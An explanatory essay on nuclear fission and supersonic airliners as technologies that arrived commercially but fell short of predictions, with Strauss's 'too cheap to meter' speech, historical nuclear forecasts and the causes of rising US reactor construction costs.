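# Nuclear Power and Supersonic Airliners: Technologies That Arrived Without Transforming

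## Predicted technologies that never arrive and those that arrive but stay small

Nuclear fission, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium, has supplied electricity to public grids since the 1950s. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that flew at about twice the speed of sound, carried paying passengers from the 1970s until the early 2000s. Both became ordinary commercial services but fell far short of what their promoters had predicted. By contrast, no one has yet sold electricity from nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, usually forms of hydrogen.

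*Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), from the EU agency Fusion for Energy, counted 83 fusion devices in operation, under construction or in planning across the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. None combines strong fusion performance with the running time and repeatability that a power station needs. Commercial dates also tend to slip. Observer's *Nuclear Fusion Energy's Long Promised Future Starts to Look Commercially Real* (2026) reported that Helion, an American start-up backed by Sam Altman, aimed in January to begin commercial operation within three years. By September the company was hedging on its timeline, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported, although its valuation had risen from 5.4 billion to 15.5 billion dollars.

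On 19 June 2026, the Wisconsin start-up Realta Fusion drew electric current directly from the moving charged particles in its test machine, according to the company's announcement, *A Fusion First* (Sutherland, 2026). The current was enough for a handful of light bulbs, but the machine did not produce net power (The Next Web, *Realta Fusion lights bulbs straight from its reactor, a commercial first*). The claim in NDTV's *India's Big Ambition* that nobody has generated a single watt from fusion is now open to dispute, depending on what one counts.

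*First generation of electric power from a fusion machine reported* (Lobner, 2026) compares the Realta fusion test with an experimental fission reactor in Idaho that lit four 200-watt bulbs on 20 December 1951. A reactor temporarily powered the small town of Arco in July 1955. The Shippingport station in Pennsylvania began supplying the grid in December 1957, and the first American station of 1,000 megawatts followed in 1974. Lobner offers this timeline as a rough guide to how long fusion might take. The comparison is probably too favorable to fusion, because the Idaho reactor ran on a self-sustaining chain reaction, while the Realta machine still consumes more energy than it returns.

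### Smil's three classes

Smil (2023), an energy scholar at the University of Manitoba, gave these two kinds of disappointment separate chapters in *Invention and Innovation*. He separates invention, the creation of something new, from innovation, the work of introducing, adopting and mastering it. "There could be plenty of invention without commensurate innovation", in the line that Yale Scientific quotes. His chapter titles, which appear on Penguin Random House's *Invention and Innovation* page, name the classes:

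- **Inventions that turned from welcome to undesirable.** The cases are leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Smil takes them to show that every major advance brings harms of its own. People knew from the start that lead was dangerous, whereas the damage from chlorofluorocarbons came to light only decades after they went on sale.
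- **Inventions that were to dominate and do not.** Here he puts airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight. Airships and supersonic aircraft show, in his view, that nobody can judge the commercial success of an invention during its early adoption. His lesson from fission concerns haste. The American industry "beached" a reactor that the Navy had developed for submarines because it offered the quickest start, and the most convenient design was not the best one for the long run.
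- **Inventions that we keep waiting for.** These are travel through near-vacuum tubes (the "hyperloop"), cereals that fix their own nitrogen, and controlled fusion. Smil concludes that scepticism is reasonable where decades of perseverance and generous funding still guarantee nothing.

Reviewers of Smil's *Invention and Innovation* disagree about how to describe the loose class of technologies that includes fission and supersonic flight. Publishers Weekly's *Invention and Innovation* says they seemed ready to dominate their markets "only to disappear". Kirkus Reviews says they never quite left a niche, because cheaper and less dangerous alternatives overtook them. "Disappear" fits airships and Concorde but not fission, since reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).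 Rao's *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism* notes that Smil concedes historians may object to the phrase "failed technology", since success depends so much on time and place.

*Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review essay in American Affairs, gives a more hostile reading. The reviewer accepts that drag, cabin size and operating cost held these technologies back, and that better aeroplanes would eventually have beaten the airship, but he argues that politics and alarming media coverage did much of the damage. In his account, newsreel film of the burning Hindenburg ended the use of airships before their poor economics could, and fission and supersonic flight later met similar hostility. Smil's classification cannot settle how much these causes mattered, because it sorts inventions by outcome rather than cause.

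The same reviewer makes a good point about the inventions still awaited. Smil's cover reproduces an 1829 cartoon by William Heath that mocks a vacuum tube to Bengal, along with the railway, the aeroplane and the motor car. Nearly everything in it except the tube existed within a century. One cartoon is a poor sample, and so are the nine cases that Smil selected because they disappointed. Those cases show that a technology can fail in each of these ways, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

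### Arrival, transformation and marginality

A technology has *arrived* when it works and is in regular commercial service, meaning that customers pay for its output on ordinary terms. Arrival can usually be dated. Shippingport meets this definition, but the Idaho light bulbs of 1951 and the temporary supply to Arco do not. A technology that is later withdrawn has still arrived, so Concorde counts.

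*Non-arrival* means that a predicted technology never reaches regular service. While research continues, as it does on fusion, we can only say that the technology has not arrived so far. A promised variant can also still be missing long after the original technology has arrived. In Pictet's *Vaclav Smil on overhyped inventions, category errors and missed opportunities*, Smil recalls first hearing Alvin Weinberg, a former director of the Oak Ridge laboratory, talk about small modular reactors in 1982, and complains that people have announced their imminent arrival ever since.

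*Transformation* means that a technology changes how a large part of the economy works, as electricity did. Most of the evidence for it is outside the technology's own industry, in factories, shops and homes that began to do things differently. Fission is at a disadvantage here, regardless of safety or politics, because its electricity is identical to electricity from a coal station. A factory that buys it has no reason to reorganise anything unless the price changes.

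*Economic marginality* means that a technology is in service but holds a small share of its market or adds little to total output. "Small" must be quantified, which can be done in at least three ways.

**Share of the market.** Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* puts renewable sources at 10,730 TWh, or 33.8% of the world's electricity in 2025. That implies a total of about 31,700 TWh, of which the nuclear figure above is 8.5%. GreentechLead's *Renewables and Nuclear Hit 43% of Global Power Mix in 2025*, which uses International Energy Agency numbers, puts low-emissions sources at 43% of generation and renewables at 34%, implying a nuclear share of about 9%. Fission's share is modest by either estimate, but it still amounts to an enormous quantity of electricity.

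A technology's share at one moment also doesn't show how fast it is growing or shrinking. Solar power generated 2,778 TWh in 2025, about as much as fission, but only 256 TWh ten years earlier. Ember expects both solar and wind to overtake nuclear in 2026. The share also depends on the choice of market. Concorde's is negligible when measured against all air travel but a good deal larger against first-class travel across the Atlantic.

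Judging a technology by the share of its forecast that it reached requires a forecast with a quantity and a date. The 1954 American promise of electricity "too cheap to meter" has neither. The early expectation that fission would take over electricity generation by the end of the twentieth century has both, and by that standard a twelfth is a very poor result. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the forecaster as much as on the technology, since a modest forecast is easy to meet. World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) gives a current forecast that can be checked later, that nuclear capacity could reach 1,457 gigawatts by 2050.

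**Gain over the next best alternative.** The American Affairs reviewer proposes that the proper test of any innovation is what would probably have happened without it. He applies this to leaded petrol, arguing that an early ban would have set aviation back by decades because no other additive at the time could produce the fuel aircraft engines needed. His estimate is hard to verify, as counterfactuals generally are, but the method matters because a technology can have a large market share and still add little over the alternative. Suppose a nuclear station sells 7.3 million megawatt-hours a year at 60 dollars each, and a gas-fired station could have supplied the same power at 70. Sales are 438 million dollars, but the gain to the economy is the 73 million dollar difference in cost, plus the value of the cleaner air.

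These distinctions also apply to doubts about the economic importance of artificial intelligence. A doubter can predict that the powerful systems developers describe will not arrive, or that they will arrive but stay marginal. A new capability counts against the first prediction but not the second. Smil's examples were of non-delivery. He observed that IBM's Watson had not replaced radiologists and that IBM announced its sale in January 2022. His critic, writing the year the book appeared, listed AI with the aeroplane among the things that were "forever a decade away" until they came.

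### The cost terms

Most explanations of why fission stayed small turn on cost, and they use a handful of technical terms.

*Capacity* is the most power a station can deliver at one moment, and the energy it produces depends on how many hours it runs. A 1,000-megawatt station running at full power all year would produce 8.76 TWh. Reactors worldwide averaged 83.7% of their maximum output in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association, and at that percentage, called the capacity factor, the station would produce about 7.3 TWh. A solar farm of equal capacity with a capacity factor of 25% would produce 2.2 TWh, so adding up the capacities of different kinds of plant gives a misleading picture of how much energy they produce.

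*Overnight construction cost* is the cost of building a power station per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest during construction, as if it were built overnight. MacroPolo (2024) gives a range of 5.5 to 10.5 billion dollars for a one-gigawatt nuclear plant, or 5,500 to 10,500 dollars per kilowatt, against 1 to 4.5 billion for a coal plant of similar size. Only estimates are available for fusion, and Observer cites some as high as 8,000 dollars per kilowatt by 2050.

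Overnight cost leaves out interest, which makes projects comparable but hides the cost of delay. If a plant has an overnight cost of 6,000 dollars per kilowatt and the builder borrows the money at 8% in equal instalments at the start of each year for six years, the debt on opening day is about 7,900 dollars per kilowatt. If the work takes twelve years, the debt is about 10,200.

*Levelised cost* combines all of this into one figure per unit of electricity. It is the constant price at which a station's lifetime sales, discounted to the present, equal its costs, discounted the same way. In the example, a station that repays its debt over 40 years at 8% and runs at 83.7% of capacity needs about 91 dollars per megawatt-hour for construction alone after a six-year build, and about 117 after a twelve-year build. If the six-year station runs only 60% of the time, the figure is 126. Fuel and staff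 add to these figures. Levelised cost is sensitive to the interest rate and to running hours, so two honest analysts can get quite different answers for the same plant.

The *learning rate* is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. *Why has nuclear power been a flop?*, an essay on reactor costs, gives 10 to 25% as the usual range across industries. When cost rises with experience, the rate is negative. The table starts from an industry that has built ten reactors and now pays 8,000 dollars per kilowatt:

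| Reactors built so far | Cost per kW, learning rate 20% | Cost per kW, learning rate −20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,000 dollars | 8,000 dollars |
| 20 | 6,400 dollars | 9,600 dollars |
| 40 | 5,120 dollars | 11,520 dollars |
| 80 | 4,096 dollars | 13,824 dollars |

Each doubling takes more new reactors than the last, with ten for the first and forty for the third, so an industry that stops getting orders also stops moving down the learning curve. According to the same essay, American reactor builders followed a normal learning curve until about 1970, but then their costs rose as they built more.

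## The promise of electricity "too cheap to meter", 1954

Lewis Strauss, a former investment banker, became chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in July 1953. The AEC built the country's nuclear weapons, encouraged private firms to find peaceful uses for atomic energy and regulated their use of it. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) covers these three duties in the Commission's early years. On 16 September 1954, Strauss spoke in New York at the twentieth anniversary of the National Association of Science Writers. No commercial nuclear station was in service (Atlantic Council, *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*). President Eisenhower had started the bulldozer that broke ground for the Shippingport nuclear station only ten days earlier.

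Strauss listed what "15 short years" had produced: the transmutation of elements, unlimited power, tracer atoms for studying living cells, and a nearly complete explanation of photosynthesis. He said it was not too much to expect that "our children" would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. They would know of great famines only from history, travel safely and at great speed over and under the seas and through the air, and live much longer than their parents.

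The fifteen years probably refer to the time since the discovery of fission at the end of 1938. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss* prints the passage in a different order, with the electricity first, which makes it easy to mistake the fifteen years for a deadline in 1969.

Strauss also told the science writers that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", but that "as a person" he felt no such inhibition. The phrase was therefore his personal prediction, not official policy. He made it at a public dinner while he was chairman of the AEC, however, and the press predictably linked it to his office.

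### Fission or fusion?

The phrase later embarrassed the nuclear industry, and some of its defenders have argued that Strauss was talking about fusion. If so, his promise concerned a technology that has not arrived, and the record of fission stations has no bearing on it. Donald Hintz, chairman of the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, argued this at a conference in 2003. An earlier trade body, the Atomic Industrial Forum, made the fullest case in 1980, citing Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. It argued that Strauss deliberately did not name the power source because the AEC's fusion programme, Project Sherwood, was still secret, and that he knew nuclear power would not be economic for some years.

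In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, reports finding nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that the speech was secretly about fusion. Staff suggestions for the speech dealt with the civilian reactor programme, including Shippingport and the new Atomic Energy Act, and the speech itself discussed the discovery of fission and whether fission power could be economical.

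A few days later, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about the quotation and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He answered that he expected the next two generations of his family to have such power, and compared it with water, which he said was already "too cheap to be metered". He said the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. When he disclosed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect, stressing "very".

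The radio answer and the 1955 remark are the strongest evidence. Even if secrecy bound Strauss on the radio too, so that he had to answer in terms of fission, it did not require him to say that the day might be close. He wouldn't have said that about a technology he thought very remote.

A memo to Strauss, *National Association of Science Writers Address* (Allardice, 1954), adds slight support for Wellock's reading. Writing thirteen days before the dinner, Allardice urged Strauss to talk about radioactive fallout and did not mention fusion power. The memo was classified, so secrecy does not explain the omission, but Allardice was pressing one topic and had no reason to list others.

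The Forum was right that Strauss cared about fusion. In August 1955 he told a television interviewer that the AEC had raised its spending on peaceful thermonuclear power by more than 1,000% in two years, according to the press report *Peaceful Uses of Atom*. But he expected fission to provide cheap electricity soon.

### What the industry expected to pay

Much wilder predictions than Strauss's had circulated since 1945. Newsweek listed atomic cars, small power plants for individual homes, and tiny generators wired into clothing to heat or cool the wearer. Mazuzan and Walker note that even the most enthusiastic promoters expected peaceful uses to take many years to develop.

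According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4*, no electricity company in the early 1950s saw a business case for a reactor, because coal was cheap and reactors looked expensive and hard to build. Companies also disliked the slogan "too cheap to meter". The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade journal Electrical World called it a "delusion" that would make electricity prices harder to explain, and its editors said that companies would happily take many more customers "with a meter in each and every one".

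The Cleveland objection is the important one. If fuel made up a fifth of a household's electricity bill, a reactor with free fuel would cut the bill by a fifth at most, and the customer would still pay for the station, the wires and the staff.

Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* interprets Strauss more charitably, as meaning a low flat monthly fee for unlimited use. His comparison with water supports this reading. Flat fees make sense when an extra unit costs the supplier almost nothing, and a reactor comes closer to that than a coal station does. But the fee must still repay the cost of construction, which alone came to 91 dollars per megawatt-hour in the previous section's worked example.

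When companies started ordering reactors in large numbers, in 1966 and 1967, they were comparing fractions of a cent per kilowatt-hour. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power supplier, published a cost comparison for its Browns Ferry station in Alabama. It estimated that a nuclear plant would cost $116 per kilowatt of capacity and a coal plant $117, and that their electricity would cost 2.40 and 2.90 mills per kilowatt-hour respectively (a mill is a tenth of a cent). Resources, the magazine of an American research institute, reported that quoted nuclear plant costs never went lower than this. A household using 500 kilowatt-hours a month would have saved 25 cents a month over coal. By June 1967 TVA estimated that its nuclear costs had risen 15% in a year and that the contest with coal was "about a standoff".

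Nobody appears to have based plans on the phrase. James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, said that "nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously". Ramey was an insider, but the behaviour of the electricity companies supports his view. Strauss did not act as if nearly free power was close either. In June 1956 he argued against a large government-financed programme of atomic stations, saying that the United States was not in a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*.

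### The forecasts that people did plan on

Official growth forecasts had much more influence than the slogan. They included numbers and dates, so they can be checked against what happened. Most give capacity in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is about what one large reactor can generate.

Forecasts of America's 1980 nuclear capacity rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 75 GW in 1964, 95 GW in 1966 and about 150 GW in 1967. With each revision, the top of the old range tended to become the bottom of the new one. The 1967 figure would have been close to 30% of all American generating capacity, at a time when reactors made up little more than 1%. The forecast stayed near 150 GW until 1971 and had dropped to 102 GW by 1974, according to Goodman and Krymm's article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. They wrote that other energy forecasts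 of the period had matched experience well, and that nuclear power was "a disturbing exception".

Reactors made up only 9% of American generating capacity in 1979, according to *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. They produced a larger share of the electricity, about 13% according to GAO's *Nuclear Power in the Coming Decades* (1979), because they run for more hours than most other plants. The 1967 forecast implies a total national capacity of about 500 GW for 1980. If the actual total was near that, reactors had some 45 GW of capacity, and the AEC's 1962 forecast, the oldest and most cautious, was the most accurate. The AEC made that forecast when the industry was small, and its less accurate 1967 forecast during a boom in orders.

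The AEC projected in 1973 that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity in 2000, which was lower than its earlier estimates. The share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on technologies whose progress stopped.

Goodman and Krymm gave 3,600 GW as the most likely world figure for 2000 and 5,300 GW as a maximum. The record output of 2025 equals that of about 370 GW of reactors running at that year's average capacity factor. The table uses this figure because, if anything, it favors the forecasters.

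| Forecast | For | Forecast value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1962 | US capacity, 1980 | 40 GW | roughly 45 GW in 1979 |
| AEC, 1967 | US capacity, 1980 | about 150 GW, near 30% of the total | roughly 45 GW, 9% of the total, in 1979 |
| AEC, 1973 | Share of US electricity, 2000 | 55.8% | about 20% |
| AEC, 1974 | US capacity, 2000 | 850 to 1,400 GW | far less (the whole world had about 370 GW in 2025) |
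| IAEA, 1974 | World capacity, 1980 | 255 GW | 190 GW at the start of 1979 |
| IAEA, 1974 | World capacity, 2000 | 3,600 GW, near 40% of the total | about 370 GW in 2025 |

The world figure for the start of 1979 comes from *Nuclear Power Development*, a later IAEA article by Krymm and Charpentier. Forecasts made six years ahead were too high by perhaps a third, and those made 25 years ahead by a factor of about ten.

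Goodman and Krymm's 1975 forecast rested largely on the price of oil, which had just quadrupled, and had little to do with cheap energy. They estimated that a reactor's fuel would cost no more than 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, even if uranium tripled in price, against 16 mills for an oil-fired station. At 65% of full output, that saves about 70 dollars a year on each kilowatt of capacity, enough to repay the extra cost of building a reactor within three or four years. On cost alone, they thought, almost every large new station from 1980 onwards should be nuclear, until reactors supplied more than 80% of the world's electricity. They then cut this projection heavily to allow for difficulties with finance, licensing and public acceptance, and still arrived at 3,600 GW.

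Strauss had promised cheap power, but planners who argued for huge nuclear growth in the 1970s believed that cheap power was over and that nuclear power would outcompete other energy sources as they became expensive.

The planners overestimated both how much electricity people would use and the share that reactors would supply, and the two errors multiplied each other. Consumption had grown by 7 to 8% a year for decades, and most forecasters expected this to continue. At 7.5%, consumption doubles in less than ten years and grows sixfold in twenty-five. Goodman and Krymm's forecast of 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, at a 40% share, implies about 9,000 GW of power stations of all kinds. If the world had needed only half that total, reactors would have reached just 1,800 GW even with the full 40% share.

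The growth had already faltered as they wrote. American demand for power fell in 1974, a drop that the government's last report on reactor construction called "entirely unexpected" (quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). In 1975 the AEC's successor cut the low forecast for American nuclear capacity in 2000 from 850 GW to 625 GW, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

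Goodman and Krymm made their forecast to estimate the demand for uranium, and concluded that the known low-cost reserves would be almost exhausted by 1990. Anyone who opened a mine on that basis was relying on reactors that were never built. The AEC had a duty to promote the industry whose growth it was forecasting, which is a reason for caution about its figures, although the IAEA's were just as inaccurate.

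### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "too cheap to meter" merges the claims that reactors would work, that their electricity would be cheap, and that cheap electricity would change daily life.

The prediction that reactors would work came true within a few years, though some people in 1954 had doubted that a reactor could supply a city. In 1955 the world had two power reactors with a combined capacity of about 7 megawatts. By 1975 it had about 200 reactors in 19 countries and 92,000 megawatts of capacity.

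Whether the prediction of cheap nuclear electricity came true depends on what "cheap" means. The fuel was cheap, as Strauss's admirers had predicted. William Laurence, the New York Times science reporter who covered the speech, expected that within a decade only hydroelectric power, which needs no fuel, could compete with nuclear fuel on price. On paper, whole nuclear stations looked slightly cheaper than coal in 1966 and about equal a year later, before construction costs climbed much further. Electricity too cheap to meter was never in prospect, and the companies said so at the time.

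The claim that cheap electricity would change daily life is untested rather than refuted, because the cheap electricity never came. The Browns Ferry estimate suggests that nuclear power could have met its builders' cost targets without most households noticing, since 25 cents a month would not change how they lived. Aluminium smelters and other heavy users of power would have gained more, and people might have found new uses for nearly free electricity.

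The Michigan researchers who surveyed public attitudes in 1953 observed that atomic power had not changed the average citizen's job, diet, house or recreation. That is still largely true in countries with dozens of reactors. Strauss was more accurate about tracer atoms, which he mentioned in the same passage. Doctors now routinely use radioactive isotopes to follow drugs through the body and to image its deep tissues.

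## Why American reactors became too expensive to build

In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered the first commercial-scale American reactor from General Electric, according to Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out?* (2016). Earlier reactors were demonstration plants of a few tens of megawatts, or a couple of hundred at most. By the last order of that era, in 1978, the cost of a kilowatt of nuclear capacity had risen about ninefold after inflation. Utilities eventually cancelled more than half of the reactors they had ordered.

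### Fixed prices and the rush of orders

Suppliers sold the first large plants under turnkey contracts, which meant they built the whole station for a fixed price and paid for any overruns. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) note in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that utilities bought plants of 600 to 800 megawatts on these terms between 1964 and 1967. General Electric and Westinghouse used the contracts to open up a market. Both lost heavily because the plants cost far more to build than the agreed prices, and they soon withdrew the offer.

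Turnkey contracts were a bargain for utilities but misled them about the cost of construction, because suppliers priced them below cost to gain a foothold in a new market. On later orders the utilities had to pay for overruns. Much of that work was done under cost-plus contracts, which repay the builder's expenses and add a fee, so the builder has little reason to economise. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, contract arrangements varied from plant to plant, and utilities sometimes changed them halfway through a failing project, which caused more delay while new firms learned the job.

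The turnkey plants also distort the historical cost curve. If the records show what the utilities paid, they leave out the losses that General Electric and Westinghouse took on these plants. Part of the apparent fall in cost from the small, expensive demonstration reactors to the turnkey plants is then due to those losses.

Utilities then rushed to order reactors. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, counts more than 200 orders after the turnkey plants, about half of them for reactors that were never completed. Utilities moved up to reactors of around 1,000 megawatts, assuming that a bigger unit would always be cheaper per kilowatt. They did so before the industry had enough experience with the previous generation, according to Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Builders often broke ground with as little as 10% of the design complete.

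### Costs and building times in the 1970s

Plants started in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less, in 2010 dollars, and plants started ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Costs also rose during construction. A 1982 analysis of 75 American plants found that final costs were two to four times the first estimates. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of plants started after 1970 in which overnight cost averaged 241% above the estimate.

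The worst case was in Washington State, where the estimated cost of a group of plants rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion. The utility cancelled several of them in the 1980s and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds.

Building times rose too, though estimates differ slightly. Koomey and Hultman found that the quickest plants started between 1966 and 1972 took around five years. The minimum then rose sharply for plants started in 1973 and peaked for those started in 1974. The Institute for Progress puts the minimum at four years in the late 1960s and eight in the mid-1970s, with three quarters of reactors taking 10 to 15 years.

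### What delay and interest do to the bill

The longer a reactor takes to build, the more debt the utility has on opening day, as the earlier comparison of six-year and twelve-year builds showed. Nuclear Engineering International's *Power market developments* describes an industry-backed study that put the overnight cost of a new American reactor, which excludes interest, at 2,950 dollars per kilowatt in 2007 dollars, and the cost with interest at 3,600 to 4,000.

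Suppose a utility spends that 2,950 dollars in six equal instalments, one at the start of each year, and pays 8% interest. When the plant opens, the utility owes about 3,900 dollars per kilowatt. If work stops for four years after the third instalment, perhaps because the utility no longer needs the power so soon, the debt on the first half of the plant keeps compounding and the total reaches about 4,680 dollars, with no extra construction. If the designs also have to change during the pause and the second half of the plant costs twice as much as planned, the overnight cost rises by half, to 4,425 dollars, and the debt at opening rises to 6,400.

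| | Debt per kW at 8% interest | Debt per kW at 15% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Six years, on budget | 3,900 dollars | 4,950 dollars |
| Four-year pause halfway | 4,680 dollars | 7,190 dollars |
| Four-year pause, and second half costs double | 6,400 dollars | 9,150 dollars |

In the worst case the utility owes more than three times the original overnight estimate, although the overnight cost rose by only 50%. The pause costs about 780 dollars at the lower interest rate and about 2,240 dollars at the higher one, so high rates raise costs most for the slowest projects.

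American interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, according to Koomey and Hultman, so the 15% column is plausible. But it exaggerates the real burden, because when inflation is high, much of a 15% rate only compensates lenders for being repaid in dollars that are worth less.

High interest rates raised the cost of American reactors that were half-built in 1980, but they don't explain the whole increase. Costs were already rising quickly years before rates peaked, even when measured as overnight costs, which exclude interest.

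### The orders cancelled before Three Mile Island

About 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979. If WISE's count of orders is right, that is some forty reactors or more. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, give the same figure for the share of cancellations between 1960 and 2010 that came before the accident. Utilities also eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, including those ordered in 1974, five years before the accident.

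Protest explains a few early cancellations. Local opposition led to the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). But electricity demand better explains the larger number of cancellations in the 1970s.

American electricity consumption grew by about 3% a year after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, rather than the 7% or so that planners had counted on. A utility that in 1970 planned its plants for 1980, assuming 7% growth, would expect demand to rise by 97%. If growth fell to 3% after 1973, demand would rise by only 51%. Nearly half of the new capacity would have no customers, and the utility would find this out after it had started building.

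Something similar happened across the country. Utilities aim to have 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, a cushion called the reserve margin. They met that target every year from 1966 to 1973. In 1974 the cushion grew to 27%. A year later it reached 35%, and until 1984 it was never below 30% or above 41%. Scott Peters of the Atomic Industrial Forum said that utilities "suddenly found that they were overcommitted". Many believed that fast growth would return and kept building, which made the surplus larger.

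The slump in demand coincided closely with the collapse in orders, but it explains the rise in cost per kilowatt less well, because costs had turned upwards before 1973. It did contribute indirectly. A utility that doesn't need a plant yet has a reason to build it slowly, and the worked example shows how much slow building adds to the cost. Koomey and Hultman, and Victor Gilinsky, then a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), think this was one of the main reasons for the longer building times. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect, and suggest comparing building times with demand growth state by state.

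### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost cooling and part of its core melted. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* attributes the accident to mechanical failure and human error. Some radioactive material escaped into the atmosphere.

The old goal of 1,000 American plants by 2000 was in trouble well before the 1979 accident. Official forecasters had cut their low estimate for 2000 by about a quarter in 1975. Many people still date the end of American reactor building to the day of the accident, and Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet. Starting from the 1,000-plant goal, they estimate that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths if it had displaced fossil fuels. Much of the harm they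 attribute to the accident would probably have happened without it.

In Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Ted Nordhaus argues that delays and costs soared after the Three Mile Island accident at the plants then under construction, which made up about a third of the American fleet. The evidence supports this claim. According to the Institute for Progress, new safety requirements added an estimated 10% to labour costs and 15% to material costs for a new plant, and builders had to apply them to half-finished plants. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews installed steel and concrete much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979.

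The accident therefore had a large effect on plants that utilities were already building, but it's much harder to show that it prevented new orders. Orders had already dwindled to almost nothing, reserve margins were twice the target, and interest rates were near their peak. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 had also opened the way for independent companies to sell power to utilities. Utilities had usually been able to pass cost overruns on to their customers, but in a competitive market investors bear them. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner whom Koomey and Hultman quote, argues that this change ended nuclear construction in the United States. His argument better explains why orders did not resume in the 1980s and 1990s than why they stopped, because they had nearly stopped by 1978.

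### How researchers measure the increase

In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) analyzed the costs of 99 individual American reactors. Busbar cost is the cost of each unit of electricity as it leaves the station, including construction, financing, fuel and staff. They compared the results with the projections that companies were then making for a new generation of reactors, and concluded that anyone whose projection is far from the historical median should justify it better.

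In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus responded with overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, including the early demonstration and turnkey plants. Earlier studies had looked mostly at the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s, and covered less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell in some periods, and the three researchers concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

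Koomey, Hultman and Grubler published their reply in the same journal within months. They had four main objections:

- **Interest.** Overnight cost leaves out the expense that makes slow projects ruinous. A study that ignores it can't give the true cost of a technology that takes five to fifteen years to build.
- **Early plants.** Demonstration reactors were so small, and turnkey plants so unusual, that the falling costs of the 1950s and 1960s say little about 1,000-megawatt reactors built after 1970.
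- **Data.** The authors had not released their figures, so nobody could check them. Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download.
- **The conclusion.** On Lovering's own graphs, the only country where costs fell in the modern period was South Korea, and those figures came from the national utility without an independent audit.

The first objection is right about what a utility has to pay, but only a figure without interest shows whether the plants themselves became more expensive to build. American costs rose several times over on either measure, so the choice hardly matters for the United States. The objection about early plants matters more, because the claim that American costs once fell with experience depends on them. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, reports that costs in seven countries fell rapidly until the late 1960s or 1970s and then rose rapidly.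 His sample also covers 58% of all reactors, so it probably uses the same data and is not independent confirmation.

Both sides accept that American costs began to climb before Three Mile Island. Lovering and her co-authors think the accident had a distinct effect on overnight cost. Koomey and his colleagues agree that it added to costs and say they never claimed otherwise.

### Where the extra money went

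Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to break the cost increase down by cause. They first plotted overnight costs for 107 American plants against cumulative capacity and found a learning rate of minus 115%. Cost slightly more than doubled with each doubling of capacity, so three doublings would make a reactor about ten times as expensive. This doesn't show that builders got worse with experience, because the rate also includes the effects of anything else that changed over those years, such as safety rules or wages.

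The industry's repeated switches to new designs cannot fully explain the rise in average costs, because costs also rose within each of the four standard reactor designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed. In three of them the first plant was the cheapest, and in the fourth it was among the cheapest.

Plants with the same reactor still differed, however, because the rest of the station varied with the site, the utility and the contractor, and the rules changed between one plant and the next. So the result doesn't refute the view that one-off designs were expensive. An earlier study by Berthelemy and Rangel, which Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, found that standardisation lowered costs in both the United States and France. But the four designs do show that buying the same reactor again was not enough to lower costs.

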